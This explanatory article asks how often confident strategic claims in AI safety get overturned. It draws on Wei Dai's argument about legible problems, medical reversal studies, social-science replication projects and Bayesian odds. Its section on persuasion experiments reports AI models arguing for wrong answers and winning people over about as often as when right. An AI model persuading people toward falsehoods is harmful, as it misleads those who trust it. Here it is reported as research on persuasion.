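# Base rates for reversal of confident strategic claims in AI safety

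## What counts as a strategic claim and as a reversal

AI safety research tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in the field choose which problems to work on largely by argument, because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. Some arguments that once guided the field look wrong today. A base rate for reversal is the share of confident claims of some kind that later evidence overturned. Medical researchers and social scientists have calculated such rates in their own fields. A base rate for AI safety would give a researcher a starting point whenever a new argument seemed to overturn her plans.

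### An argument against one's own work

Suppose a researcher trains AI models to refuse requests for help building a biological weapon. In November 2025 she reads Wei Dai's forum post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risks for many years, sorts safety problems by whether company leaders and policymakers can understand them.

Dai argues that leaders will probably hold back a model while a problem they understand (a "legible" one) looks unsolved, but may well release it while an obscure problem (an "illegible" one) remains open, because they do not see it. Solving a legible problem therefore removes one of the things delaying release and brings forward the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. That leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. Dai concludes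 that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value", much like work that makes AI more capable. When a reader asked for an example of a legible problem, he named, among others, getting models not to help terrorists build bioweapons, which is her job.

Dai's post changed readers' views by very different amounts. The person who chose it for the forum's curated list called it "a simple and obvious argument that I have never heard before". A reader who had spent part of the previous month thinking about AI and weapons of mass destruction ended up caring slightly less about that subject. Another distrusted any argument that someone should hold back from doing a plainly good thing because other people will respond to it badly.

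Several readers instead disputed a premise, doubting that leaders would halt for a problem merely because they understood it. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. If leaders release models despite visible faults, fixing those faults does not speed up release, and the argument is weaker. Dai replied that the argument would then apply to whichever problems do delay release. He counts bioweapons refusals among these at most companies.

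The post doesn't estimate how many weeks or months of delay an unsolved legible problem causes, so she has no number to check. She has only a chain of reasoning that seems rather good to her but conflicts with the direction of her career.

### Strategic claims, findings and forecasts

A strategic claim is a claim about whether an action, plan or research direction makes the outcome of advanced AI better or worse. "Training models to refuse bioweapons requests makes the world safer" is one, and so is Dai's claim that such work may do harm.

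Strategic claims usually rest on measured findings and forecasts, and people easily mistake one for another. Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) includes a finding and a forecast from the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model toward the answers human raters prefer. Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, cites the company's finding that raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times its size trained without it. Anyone with the two models and some raters could repeat this comparison. Ngo also recalls the researcher Jan Leike arguing in 2019, to the safety team at DeepMind, for timelines to AGI of about six years, a forecast that can be checked once that time has passed.

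Whether working on RLHF was a good idea is a strategic question. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, argued that avoiding it would leave people underestimating AI for longer, so progress would come later but faster and more abruptly. Ngo thinks the work contributed directly to ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into the race to build AGI. Settling the question would require knowing how the decade would have gone if nobody had developed RLHF, which no one can observe.

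A strategic claim can therefore be overturned even if the finding it rests on remains correct. The raters' preference is encouraging for anyone who wants a useful product, but Ngo uses the same result as evidence against Christiano's defence. Ngo argues that if RLHF improved the models that much, it probably contributed to ChatGPT's success, and so to the rush that followed.

### Crucial considerations

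The arguments our researcher has met are of the kind the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls crucial considerations. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a 2014 talk in Oxford, he defined a crucial consideration as one that would overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach about how to direct our efforts. He meant a major change of direction or priority rather than a small correction.

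His illustration is a walker in a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. The walker fine-tunes how much water to pour away and which bearing to follow, then discovers that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle might point anywhere. The work on the bearing is now worthless because it assumed the compass was accurate.

The loose magnet removes the walker's reason for thinking he is going the right way, but he may still, by luck, be heading straight for his destination. Dai's argument goes further, at least in its stronger form, because it gives a reason to think the researcher should turn around.

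Bostrom is also concerned with that stronger kind of case, and uses the "sign" of a thing to mean whether we should want more or less of it. In one of his examples, a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. He suggests that this may have made the world worse in expectation if faster computer science mainly brings forward dangerous AI. He also warns that a series of such considerations can bear on the same question and point in alternating directions, which he calls a deliberation ladder.

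### Reversals, sign flips and five labels

A reversal occurs when later, better evidence shows that a claim people confidently accepted was wrong, because the claimed effect is absent or goes in the opposite direction. The stronger kind of reversal is a sign flip, where something people thought would help turns out to harm, or vice versa.

Both definitions require evidence, so a clever essay or a change of fashion does not reverse a claim. Dai's post challenges the claim that refusal training makes the world safer, but its publication did not make that claim false and does not count as a reversal. Dai's challenge is also a strategic claim, and it could turn out to be wrong too.

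Once evidence arrives, a claim can have one of four outcomes. A fifth label covers claims whose defenders say critics misread them. The bioweapons entries in the table are made up.

| Label | What later evidence shows | How it might look for bioweapons refusals | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | The effect is real and about as large as people believed | Refusals stop a fair number of attackers and do not hasten AGI | No |
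| Holds but smaller | The effect runs the expected way but is weaker | Refusals stop a few attackers; most find the information elsewhere | No |
| Comes to nothing | There is no effect worth counting | Every attacker simply switches to a model that does not refuse | Yes |
| Sign flip | The effect runs the other way | Refusals hasten AGI, and the lost time costs more than the refusals save | Yes |
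| Contested | Defenders and critics disagree about what the claim was | Defenders say they only ever promised to stop amateurs | Undecided |

A claim that "holds but smaller" can still change a decision. Someone choosing between two projects may have good reason to switch if the effect of hers shrinks to a tenth, even though the claim behind it was right about direction. Dai's phrase "low or even negative" covers several rows of the table, and each needs different evidence. Showing that refusal training does little good would require evidence about attackers and what else they can use. Showing that it does net harm would also require evidence that it hastens AGI and that the lost time outweighs the attacks prevented.

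This is why sign flips are hard to establish. Ngo argues that alignment researchers (who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) set out to advance safety faster than AI capabilities and mostly achieved the opposite. A reader commenting on his companion post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, asked what the balance between safety and capabilities would have been if nobody had attempted alignment research in public. Without an answer, the field's record shows that capabilities advanced a great deal and that alignment researchers did much of the advancing, but it doesn't show that the plan made the balance worse. Ngo also says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

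The same discussion contains an example of a contested claim. Dai cited as bad strategy a plan by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, to build a self-improving AI with a small team, which he said MIRI had held for years. Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating how well this summed up MIRI's strategy. He said the plan began with solving the basic theory of how agents reason, which would have changed the strategic picture before anyone built anything. Dai cited a plan MIRI had stated around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and a former employee's account. Nobody can say whether events refuted the plan until the two sides agree on what it was. Classifying such a case as a reversal or a survivor would skew the count of reversals up or down, so it gets its own label.

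### How far to move, in odds

To put "How far should she move?" more exactly, how probable should she think it is that her work does harm, now that she has read the post? Her prior is the probability she gave this before reading the post, and her posterior is the probability she should give it afterwards.

A sensible prior often comes from a base rate, the share of cases in some group, called the reference class, that turn out a given way. The reader who distrusted Dai's pattern of reasoning was informally using a reference class. He grouped the argument with others claiming that a good deed will backfire because of how people respond, a class he thinks poorly of. Dai answered by comparing it to the argument that making AI more capable does harm, which many people in AI safety accept. The choice of class can matter more than anything in the argument itself, and people disagree about whether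 any class suits AI strategy.

The rule for getting from prior to posterior is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in odds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* includes the odds form among its principal rules of inference:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. There is 1 sick patient for every 4 healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives a patient who tests positive odds of 3 to 4 of being sick, a probability of 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%. Counting patients gives the same result: of 100 patients, 18 of the 20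 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick.

The same reasoning applies to the researcher as to the doctor. Her "test" is that she read the argument and it convinced her. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five arguments like Dai's is right. If true arguments of this kind convince her 90% of the time and false ones 30% of the time, her probability that the argument is right should rise from 20% to 43%. She should still think her work probably does no harm.

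This result depends mostly on the assumption that false arguments convince her only 30% of the time, which is generous. People who write about AI strategy are clever and practised, and the arguments that reach her have already impressed somebody enough to pass them on. Suppose false arguments convince her 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to 90/80, or 1.125, the odds become 9 to 32, and her probability rises only from 20% to 22%, although reading the post felt the same to her in both cases. If false arguments convinced her as often as true ones, the ratio would be 1 and her probability should not change. The blogger Scott Alexander draws this conclusion about unorthodox theories of ancient history in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He argues that if he knows false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true.

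Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this ratio directly in real people in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They gave undergraduates two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then had an AI model argue for either the right or the wrong answer. On the questions students had been least sure about, the model won them over 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The difference is within the noise, so the ratio is about 1. In students' opening conversations, which concerned questions they felt confident about, the figures were 84% and 57%, a ratio of about 1.5. That would take our researcher from 20% to 27%.

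An earlier experiment, reported in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), found a higher ratio. People paid for correct quiz answers chose the answer an AI persuader favoured 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. That ratio of about 1.9 is enough to raise a probability of 20% to 33%. But many of these people would have picked the right answer without a persuader, so the ratio partly reflects what they already knew. Jones and colleagues counted only conversations in which the model disagreed with the student's own answer, so their ratio is the better guide to what an argument adds.

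Answering quiz questions after five minutes of chat is very different from thinking about AI strategy for a month. Still, a researcher weighing Dai's argument is probably more like the unsure student than the confident one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a question are poorly equipped to spot false claims about it. Researchers seldom learn the correct answers in AI strategy, and in a version of the experiment where students never learned them either, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (89% against 90%).

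Dai's argument depends on companies actually delaying releases over problems like hers. She can check whether they do, which is a better test than her feeling of being convinced. Suppose she finds clear cases of such delays, and thinks she would be four times as likely to find them if the argument were right than if it were wrong. If this evidence is independent of her first impression, she can multiply the ratios, and 1/4 × 1.5 × 4 gives odds of 6 to 4, or 60%. In this example, checking changes her estimate much more than reading the argument did.

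Every figure for her in this calculation was an assumption, including the one in five. Bostrom said in his talk that changes in expected value are "probably smaller than they appear", but not how much smaller. To do better, she would need to know how often confident claims of this kind, including refutations, have later failed, and how much to shrink her update given that frequency.

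## How often trials overturn established medical practice

Medicine has unusually good records of confident claims that later failed, because doctors put their beliefs into practice and researchers may later test those practices in trials. In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, so that on average the groups differ only in what they receive. A medical reversal occurs when such a trial finds that a treatment already in use is no better than doing less or than the practice it replaced. Published reversal rates range from 4% to 54%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the studies' denominators and in how they selected cases.

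### From 3,017 trials to 396 reversals

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered the 7,036 original research articles published in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of these, 3,017 reported randomized trials of a medical practice. The review took about 7,000 person-hours.

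The team first excluded 1,373 trials of practices that nobody yet used outside trials, which left 1,644 trials of established practices. In 1,229 of these, the practice did well or the result was unclear. The other 415 were tentative reversals. For each one, the team looked for a systematic review, which gathers and weighs all the trials on a question. Reviews contradicted 19 of them, leaving 396.

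That last check was weaker than it sounds. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396. Another 109 had inconclusive reviews and 78 had none, so nearly half stayed on the list because no review contradicted them.

The entries also differ in kind. Surgeons had been infusing chemotherapy directly into the liver's artery for cancers that had spread there, but this showed no survival benefit in a trial, where median survival was 14.7 months, against 14.8 with an ordinary drip. Activity trackers had the opposite of the intended effect, as dieters who wore them lost 3.5 kg over two years while those without them lost 5.9 kg. Compression stockings after a stroke fell between these two cases, because they barely changed the rate of blood clots (10% against 10.5%) but raised the rate of adverse events from 1% to 5%.

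Other entries are less convincing. The sleeping pill zopiclone was counted as a reversal based on a trial with 16 people on the drug and 12 on placebo, and a trial that small can easily miss a real effect. Yearly mammograms for women in their forties were also counted. In a trial of 160,921 women, deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the screened group, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher. The trial counted as negative because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a benefit that many women would want. Failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than showing there is none, so some of the 396 would be better labelled undecided. The team also counted a reversal when a trial compared two established treatments and the more expensive one did no better, even if both worked.

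The journal's reviewers asked whether the definition was too broad, since some of these practices might never have been widely used. Herrera-Perez and colleagues replied that each practice either appeared in guidelines or was demonstrably used outside trials, but they conceded that this could mean anything from "some use to near total use". Their list may therefore include treatments that only a few hospitals had adopted, which are poor examples of confident claims.

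### The same reversals, divided differently

Herrera-Perez and colleagues found 396 reversals among 1,644 randomized trials of established practices, a rate of 24%. They reported 13% because they divided by all the randomized trials, including 1,373 trials of new treatments. Those trials could not have produced a reversal, since there was no established practice to overturn. If only the 209 confirmed reversals count, the rate among trials of established practices is 13%.

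Vinay Prasad, who worked on that study, had earlier led *A decade of reversal* (2013), which reviewed 363 tests of established practice published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive. Without the inconclusive tests, the reversal rate is 51%. A third count, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals*, found 64 reversals in cancer research from 2009 to 2018.

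| Where the reversals appeared | Reversals | Share of all original articles | Share of all studies of a medical practice | Share of studies of an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general journals | 396 | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 146 | 7% | 11% | 40% |
| Oncology journals | 64 | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Which count has the higher reversal rate depends on the denominator. Herrera-Perez and colleagues remarked that their rate across all studies, 13%, was slightly higher than the 11% in the earlier, single-journal count. Among tests of established practice, however, their rate is far lower, 24% against 40%. Studies of new treatments made up a larger share of the earlier count (73%, against 46%), which lowered its overall reversal rate.

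Part of the remaining gap may come from the journal. In the 2019 count, the *New England Journal* had about 9 reversals per 100 original articles, compared with 4 or 5 in the other two journals. Differences in how trials are classified probably matter too. In *Evidence Reversal*, Qureshi (2017) reviewed the *New England Journal* for 2000 to 2016 and judged that 54% of 611 randomized trials of established practice were reversals. The two periods overlap for ten years, yet the rates differ by 14 percentage points.

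### Famous findings, followed forward

All these counts start with a trial and look back at the practice it tested. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) instead starts with the claims. It covers 49 clinical studies published between 1990 and 2003, each cited more than a thousand times. Forty-five of them claimed that a treatment worked. Ioannidis compared these with later studies that were similar in size or larger, or that had better controls.

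Later research contradicted 7 of the 45 claims (16%). For another 7, it found that the first study had overstated the benefit, which was half the original size or less, did not last, or held only for some patients. These belong under "holds but smaller". For instance, flavonoids were first linked to a 68% lower risk of heart disease, but later research put the reduction at 20%. Later studies confirmed 20 claims (44%), and nobody had adequately retested the remaining 11. Among the 34 claims that were adequately retested, 21% were contradicted and 41% were either contradicted or overstated.

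Study design made a large difference. Six of the 45 studies were not randomized. They were either observations of people who chose their own treatment or descriptions of a handful of patients. The findings of five of these six failed or shrank, compared with 9 of the 39 randomized trials. The contrast is sharper for outright contradictions, which affected 4 of the 6 nonrandomized studies and 3 of the 39 randomized trials.

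Six studies are very few, though, and they do not represent six separate claims, since two of them concerned vitamin E and heart disease, one in men and one in women. All seven contradicted studies, randomized or not, concerned only four treatments: vitamin E, hormone therapy, an antibody for blood poisoning and inhaled nitric oxide. Counting treatments instead of papers would leave very few cases for calculating a rate.

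Hormone therapy is the best known of the four. Doctors began giving hormones to women after menopause in the 1940s. Studies in the 1970s linked oestrogen taken alone to cancer of the womb lining, so doctors added a second hormone they thought would counter the risk. Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that these hormones were the most commonly prescribed medications by the 1990s.

Many people also believed that hormones protected the heart, and two different kinds of study seemed to support this. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study, which followed 48,470 women, reported 44% fewer coronary events among those who took hormones. These women had chosen to take them, and may have been healthier or better cared for to begin with. But in 1995 a randomized trial of 875 women found that hormones improved blood measures associated with heart disease, and the researchers inferred that hormones would reduce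 heart disease itself.

In 1998, a trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease found that hormones did not protect them against coronary events. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or placebo, reported that the hormones raised coronary events by 29%, the opposite of the protection originally claimed.

Ioannidis points out that nobody refuted the 1995 trial's blood measurements. The trial's inference from those measurements to heart attacks failed, much as a strategic claim about AI can fail while the finding it rests on still holds. The reversal is also specific to coronary events. A 2015 pooled analysis, quoted by Herrera-Perez and colleagues, found that hormone therapy had no effect on the risk of death from heart disease or from any cause. Someone who cared only about deaths would say that the expected benefit was absent,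 not that it had reversed.

### Time at risk

A reversal rate means little without knowing how long the claims have been open to testing. Epidemiologists call the period during which an event could happen to a subject its time at risk. Ioannidis followed highly cited randomized trials and found that later research had contradicted the results or found smaller effects for 8 of the 23 published between 1990 and 1995, but only 1 of the 16 published later. The later trials may have been better, but there had also been less time to find them wrong, and he warned that more of them might be overturned.

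Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, in *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, dealt with this by giving every claim a long follow-up. They took 408 double-blind randomized trials that a service for family doctors had summarised between 2002 and 2005. The service's editors pick studies for sound method and for outcomes that patients care about. In 2019 the team compared each trial's conclusion with what a medical reference work, DynaMed, then advised. They found 35 reversals, or 9%, over 12 to 17 years. (Ruchon's thesis, an earlier version of the work, has 34.)

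If the reversals were spread evenly over time, about 0.6% of the trials' findings were reversed each year. Someone who checked the 408 trials after two years would have expected to find about five reversals, and might have concluded that the findings were 99% reliable.

Reversals in cancer medicine also take a long time. Steven Novella, a neurologist who edits Science-Based Medicine, cites a median of nine years between the adoption of a cancer practice and the trial that reversed it, with a range of one to fifty years. A check five years after adoption would have missed more than half of those reversals.

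The age of a claim is only a rough measure of its exposure to reversal, because a claim is at risk only while people are gathering new evidence on its question, and interest in a question can lapse for years. Ruchon (2019), in *Medical reversals in primary health care*, found reversals for 2 of the 114 trials from 2002 but for 32 of the 280 from the three years after. If time were all that mattered, the oldest group should have had the highest rate. However, the numbers are small and the ages differ by three years at most, so the result may be due to chance or a difference in topics.

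A correct claim can also become wrong when conditions change. For decades doctors recommended daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. Then smoking declined and heart disease became less common, so aspirin prevented fewer heart attacks but still caused bleeding in the gut. Ruchon and colleagues write that the harms now seem to outweigh the benefit.

About half of their 35 reversals went from "does not work" to "works". In 2003 a trial of 184 children with sore throats found that a steroid, dexamethasone, did not bring pain relief noticeably sooner. Six years later a review that pooled eight trials found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner. A researcher who drops a practice because of a negative result may therefore also be wrong. Ioannidis makes a similar point about his own sample, that a later study is not necessarily right just because it is larger or better controlled.

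Whether a trial counts as a reversal can be uncertain. Ruchon had two raters judge each of the 408 trials separately. They initially disagreed on 67, including 21 of the 34 that were finally classified as reversals.

### Recommendations that survive to the next guideline

Doctors often act on guidelines, which committees write based on research. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) studied the strongest recommendations in American heart guidelines, called "class I", which are for treatments or procedures that doctors should use. They took 619 of these from 11 guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 and looked for each one in the next edition.

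Of the 619 recommendations, the committees had kept 495 (80%), weakened or reversed 57 (9%) and left out 67 (11%). Almost all of the 57 were weakened rather than reversed. According to Medical Xpress' *Study examines variation in cardiology practice guidelines over time* (2014), contrary advice replaced only 0.3% of the recommendations, or about two. The omissions are harder to interpret, because a committee may drop advice that was wrong or advice that every cardiologist already follows. Neuman and colleagues urged committees to explain such changes.

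Recommendations that rested on several randomized trials were clearly more likely to survive than those with less evidence. Committees kept 90.5% of them, compared with 81.0% of those that rested on one trial or on observational studies and 73.7% of those that rested on opinion. After Neuman and colleagues adjusted for differences between guidelines, the odds of losing a recommendation were 3.1 times as high for opinion as for several trials, and 3.5 times as high for a single trial or observational data. Those two estimates are too imprecise to show whether one trial is any better than opinion.

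The share of class I recommendations kept also varied by guideline. One guideline kept 94% and another kept 15%, so an average of 80% would have misled a doctor who relied on either. However, the 15% figure is based on very few recommendations.

Strongly worded medical recommendations often lack strong evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* covers 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, with 10,923 recommendations. Committees put 49% of these in class I, the strongest class, but only 14% of all the recommendations had the highest level of evidence, and 46% rested on expert opinion. Even if every recommendation with the highest level of evidence was in class I, about 71% of class I recommendations would still have lacked it.

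A high survival rate among recommendations also does not show that the advice was right, because a committee can carry a recommendation forward for decades without anyone testing it. If a new committee drops a recommendation only because it disagrees with the old one, and not because better evidence has come in, that is not a reversal.

### Researchers test what they already doubt

Trials are expensive, and few people will pay for one to confirm what everyone already accepts. Novella objects to the 40% figure because scientists' decision to study a practice suggests that it was already in question. The reviewers of the 2019 count likewise saw no point in a trial of something already proven. If doubtful practices are more likely to be tested, the reversal rate will be higher among tested practices than among all practices.

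The failure rate across all established practices depends partly on the ones nobody tests. Suppose a hospital has 100 established practices, researchers test the 20 most doubtful, and 24% of those fail, which is about 5. If only 5% of the other 80 would fail, that adds 4, and the overall rate is about 9%. If the untested practices are as bad as the tested ones, the overall rate is 24%. They could even be worse, since some practices escape testing because doctors never thought to question them. Trials of established practice cannot settle this because they provide no data on untested practices.

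Journals also select which studies to publish, and people disagree about how this affects the count of reversals. Novella suspects that prestigious journals like to publish reversals, which would make the count too high. The reviewers of the 2019 paper thought that publication bias keeps reversals from being published, so the true number would be higher than the count.

The objection is weaker for counts that begin with claims. Ruchon and colleagues included trials whether or not anyone had doubted them. But they could not separate trials that later evidence had confirmed from trials that nobody had followed up, and they counted both as "not reversed", so their 9% is probably too low even for the carefully screened trials they studied. Ioannidis's 16% has errors in both directions. Famous findings attract large retests that ordinary findings never get, which raises the figure, but 11 of his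 45 claims had not been properly retested, which lowers it. He also matched his famous studies with less-cited ones from the same journals and years. Of the 38 in that group with a positive result, later research contradicted 2, a lower share, though the difference could be due to chance.

| Rate | Group it describes | Likely error if applied to established practices in general |
|---|---|---|
| 13% to 54% | Established practices that somebody chose to test | Too high, since doubt attracts trials; trials too small to detect a benefit push it higher still |
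| 16% | Highly cited claims that a treatment works | Unclear: fame attracts retests, but a quarter had none |
| 9% | Well-run trials relevant to family doctors | Too low, since editors had screened out weak studies and untested findings count as stable |
| 9% | Top-grade heart recommendations weakened or reversed by the next edition | Unclear: committees can keep untested advice, but most of these changes only softened it |

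## How often social science findings fail when repeated

The medical counts mostly cover practices that somebody already doubted. Social scientists have partly avoided this problem by picking published claims at random and repeating the studies with new data, which is called replication. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the largest project of this kind, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers. According to The New York Times (2026), the DARPA manager who proposed it wanted a kind of credit score for science, so that people would know which findings could support a policy. About half of the findings replicated. In most of the other cases the effect disappeared, and it rarely changed direction.

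### From 3,900 papers to 164

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, started with 3,900 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals covering business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. The team chose the papers at random, keeping journals and years in proportion, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication.

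Which studies were repeated then depended on finding teams with the right skills, enough money and enough time. Teams began work on 198 papers and finished 164, or 11% of those eligible. Some papers contained several claims, so they tested 274 claims in all.

These limits changed the mix of fields. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the replicated papers, while political science fell from 14% to 9%. Teams were probably less likely to take on costly studies, and nobody knows whether those are more or less reliable than cheap ones. Teams completed replications of 23% of the papers that became eligible in the project's first phase and only 3% of those from the second, yet the success rates were almost the same (49.5% and 48.0%). This is mildly reassuring, but only 25 of the replicated papers came from the second phase.

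The team also replicated only positive results, meaning claims that an effect or relationship exists. This excluded few claims, because about 90% of those in a subsample of 200 papers were statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that far from zero if there were no effect.

Most of the replications had high power, which is the probability of a significant result if the effect really is a given size. Their median power was 99.6% for an effect as large as the original study reported, and their median sample was 545, compared with 206 in the originals. Given the average power that Tyner and colleagues report, about 93% of the replications should have succeeded if every original estimate had been exactly right.

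### Vanished effects and sign flips

The replication success rate was only 49.3%. The counts in the table include fractions because each claim in a paper with several claims counts as a fraction of that paper.

| Result of the replication | Papers (of 164) | Share of papers | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, in the original direction | 80.8 | 49.3% | 55.1% |
| No significant effect | 66.2 | 40.4% | 35.8% |
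| Significant, in the opposite direction | 16.0 | 9.7% | 8.8% |

When a finding failed, the effect was therefore about four times as likely to disappear as to reverse. This matters to the researcher who trains models to refuse bioweapons requests, because the stronger form of Dai's argument predicts a reversal. If her belief in her work were like a typical social science finding, the work would have a substantial chance of doing nothing but a much smaller chance of doing harm.

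Chance alone does not explain the opposite results. If an effect is zero, a replication will find a significant effect in the opposite direction 2.5% of the time. Even if all 164 effects were zero, that would produce only about 4 such papers, compared with the 16 observed. In some of the 16, the true effect may run opposite to the original claim. Others may reflect differences in the people studied or the circumstances, since a replication may take place a decade later in another country. A single replication is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

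Opposite results were rarer still when researchers kept the original data and changed only the analysis. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, each using methods they thought reasonable. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% to no effect or an unclear result, and 2% to the opposite effect.

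### Effects less than half the size

Tyner and colleagues converted as many results as they could to a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of variation in one thing associated with variation in the other, so this share fell from about 6% to about 1%. In 80% of the papers, the effect was smaller in the replication than in the original study.

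Some decline is expected whenever people choose results for being significant. The median effect size fell from 0.28 to 0.11 when teams collected new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 when they used existing data that the original researchers had not used, such as another survey. The two kinds of replication succeeded about equally often by the significance test (48% and 51%), possibly because the studies using existing data had less power.

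Some of the 40% that showed no significant effect may be real effects that are much weaker than reported. A study with 545 participants will almost always detect a correlation of 0.25, but will detect one of 0.10 only about two times in three. Under the labels used for strategic claims, these weaker effects belong in "holds but smaller", which is not a reversal, so SCORE's 49% success rate does not mean that the other 51% of claims were wrong.

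### Why thirteen measures disagree

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 yes-or-no tests of replication, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the test with the highest rate, a replication succeeds if the pooled estimate from the original study and the replication is significant in the original direction. Under the test with the lowest rate, it succeeds only if the original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the new data.

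Suppose an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people found 0.10. The replication's confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes the original 0.25, so the replication failed by the interval test. It still succeeded by the pooling test, because the pooled estimate is 0.14, nearly four standard errors from zero.

The pooling test is very lenient because it counts the original study's evidence again, and that study was significant by design. If the replication in this example had found a correlation of only 0.02, which is practically zero, the pooled estimate would be 0.08 and still significant. The interval test is strict in a different way, because it treats the original estimate as exact and also fails a replication that finds a larger effect.

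Someone who only wants to know whether an effect exists might accept the pooled estimate, provided nobody selected the original result for being positive. The example is a bad failure for anyone who needs to know the size of the effect.

In a reanalysis, *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) found that none of these tests can reliably establish whether a replication succeeded at the usual sample sizes, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. López-Nicolás then combined each pair using methods that correct for likely bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original, but 59% to 81% of the pairs, depending on the method, still showed a significant effect. This further suggests that many of the failed claims were exaggerated rather than baseless.

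### Earlier projects

SCORE's success rate lies between those of two well-known earlier projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 psychology studies, and 36% of the replications were significant in the original direction. (The often-quoted 39% comes from the replicators' own judgements.) Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), and 13 (62%) replicated. In both projects the replicated effects averaged about half their original size. Psychology's rate was higher in SCORE (49%) than in the 2015 project, but chance or the choice of journals could explain the difference. SCORE's main advance is its breadth across fields. Its rates ran from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, where teams tested only 13 papers, and chance could explain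 the differences between fields.

### Can people tell which claims will replicate?

SCORE also tested whether people can predict which claims will fail to replicate. If readers could do this, a base rate would matter less, because they could judge each claim on its merits. One group of forecasters traded on prediction markets, where the price of a contract on a claim serves as the estimated probability that it will replicate. Another group, repliCATS, discussed each claim in small teams, then combined their individual estimates with a formula.

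Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked the predictions of markets and discussion groups against 37 replications. The markets classified a median of 73% correctly, and the discussion groups 68%. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, both methods ranked the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. These results are useful but imprecise, because with only 37 claims, a measured accuracy of 73% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 85%.

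Experience may not help much. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), which used a similar discussion method, beginners and experienced forecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy.

*Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) describes three automated systems its researchers built, none of which could distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compares human and machine predictions with the outcomes and reports a median correlation of only 0.23.

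The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, then held a public forecasting contest. It scored each team by the average squared gap between its forecasts and the outcomes, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and a team that gave every claim a 50% chance would score 0.25. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), none of the ten teams in the opening round beat 0.25. The organisers then released that round's outcomes for teams to train on, and all 15 teams in the next round beat 0.25.

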